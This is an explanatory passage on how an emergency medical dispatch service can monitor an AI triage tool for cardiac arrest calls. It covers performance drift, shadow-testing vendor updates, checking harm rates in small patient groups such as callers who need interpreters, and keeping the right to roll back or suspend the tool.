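A tool that has passed every stage can still get worse, as researchers in the Swedish ranking trial suspected when they retrained their model. A decline is slow to show up in outcomes. In a service with 25 cardiac arrests a month, a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% adds two or three missed arrests a month, which could easily be chance. Over a year, the service would miss about 75 arrests instead of 45, a much clearer difference, but one found too late for many patients. The service should therefore also watch signs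 that change within days, such as the share of calls flagged, the amount of missing data and how often staff overrule the tool.

A software update can change a tool's behaviour, so a clean record for the old version may not apply to the new one. The contract should require the vendor to announce every update, including changes to any language model the product uses. The service can then run the new version in shadow beside the old one. If they disagree on 100 of 10,000 calls, a clinician can review those 100 before the service switches. This will show most of what the update changed, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

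Errors in small groups of patients need separate monitoring. Suppose 5% of callers need an interpreter. After 10,000 calls without harm, the service can rule out harm rates above 0.03% for callers overall, but only above 0.6% for those who need an interpreter. The overall rate can be low even when one group faces a much higher risk, so the service should review a larger share of that group's calls. If it finds a problem, it can stop using the tool for those calls and keep it for the rest.

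A supervisor on a night shift must be able to move the pilot back a stage easily. She needs a written list of triggers, a switch that hides the output while the software keeps recording, and staff who have practised working without it. Before signing a contract, the service should also secure the legal right to move back a stage or suspend the tool, and to see what happens to the patients it affects. Seattle's fire chief told Beekman that bringing back time standards for nurse-ordered ambulances would require the contractor's agreement, because the company had signed a new five-year contract in 2025.
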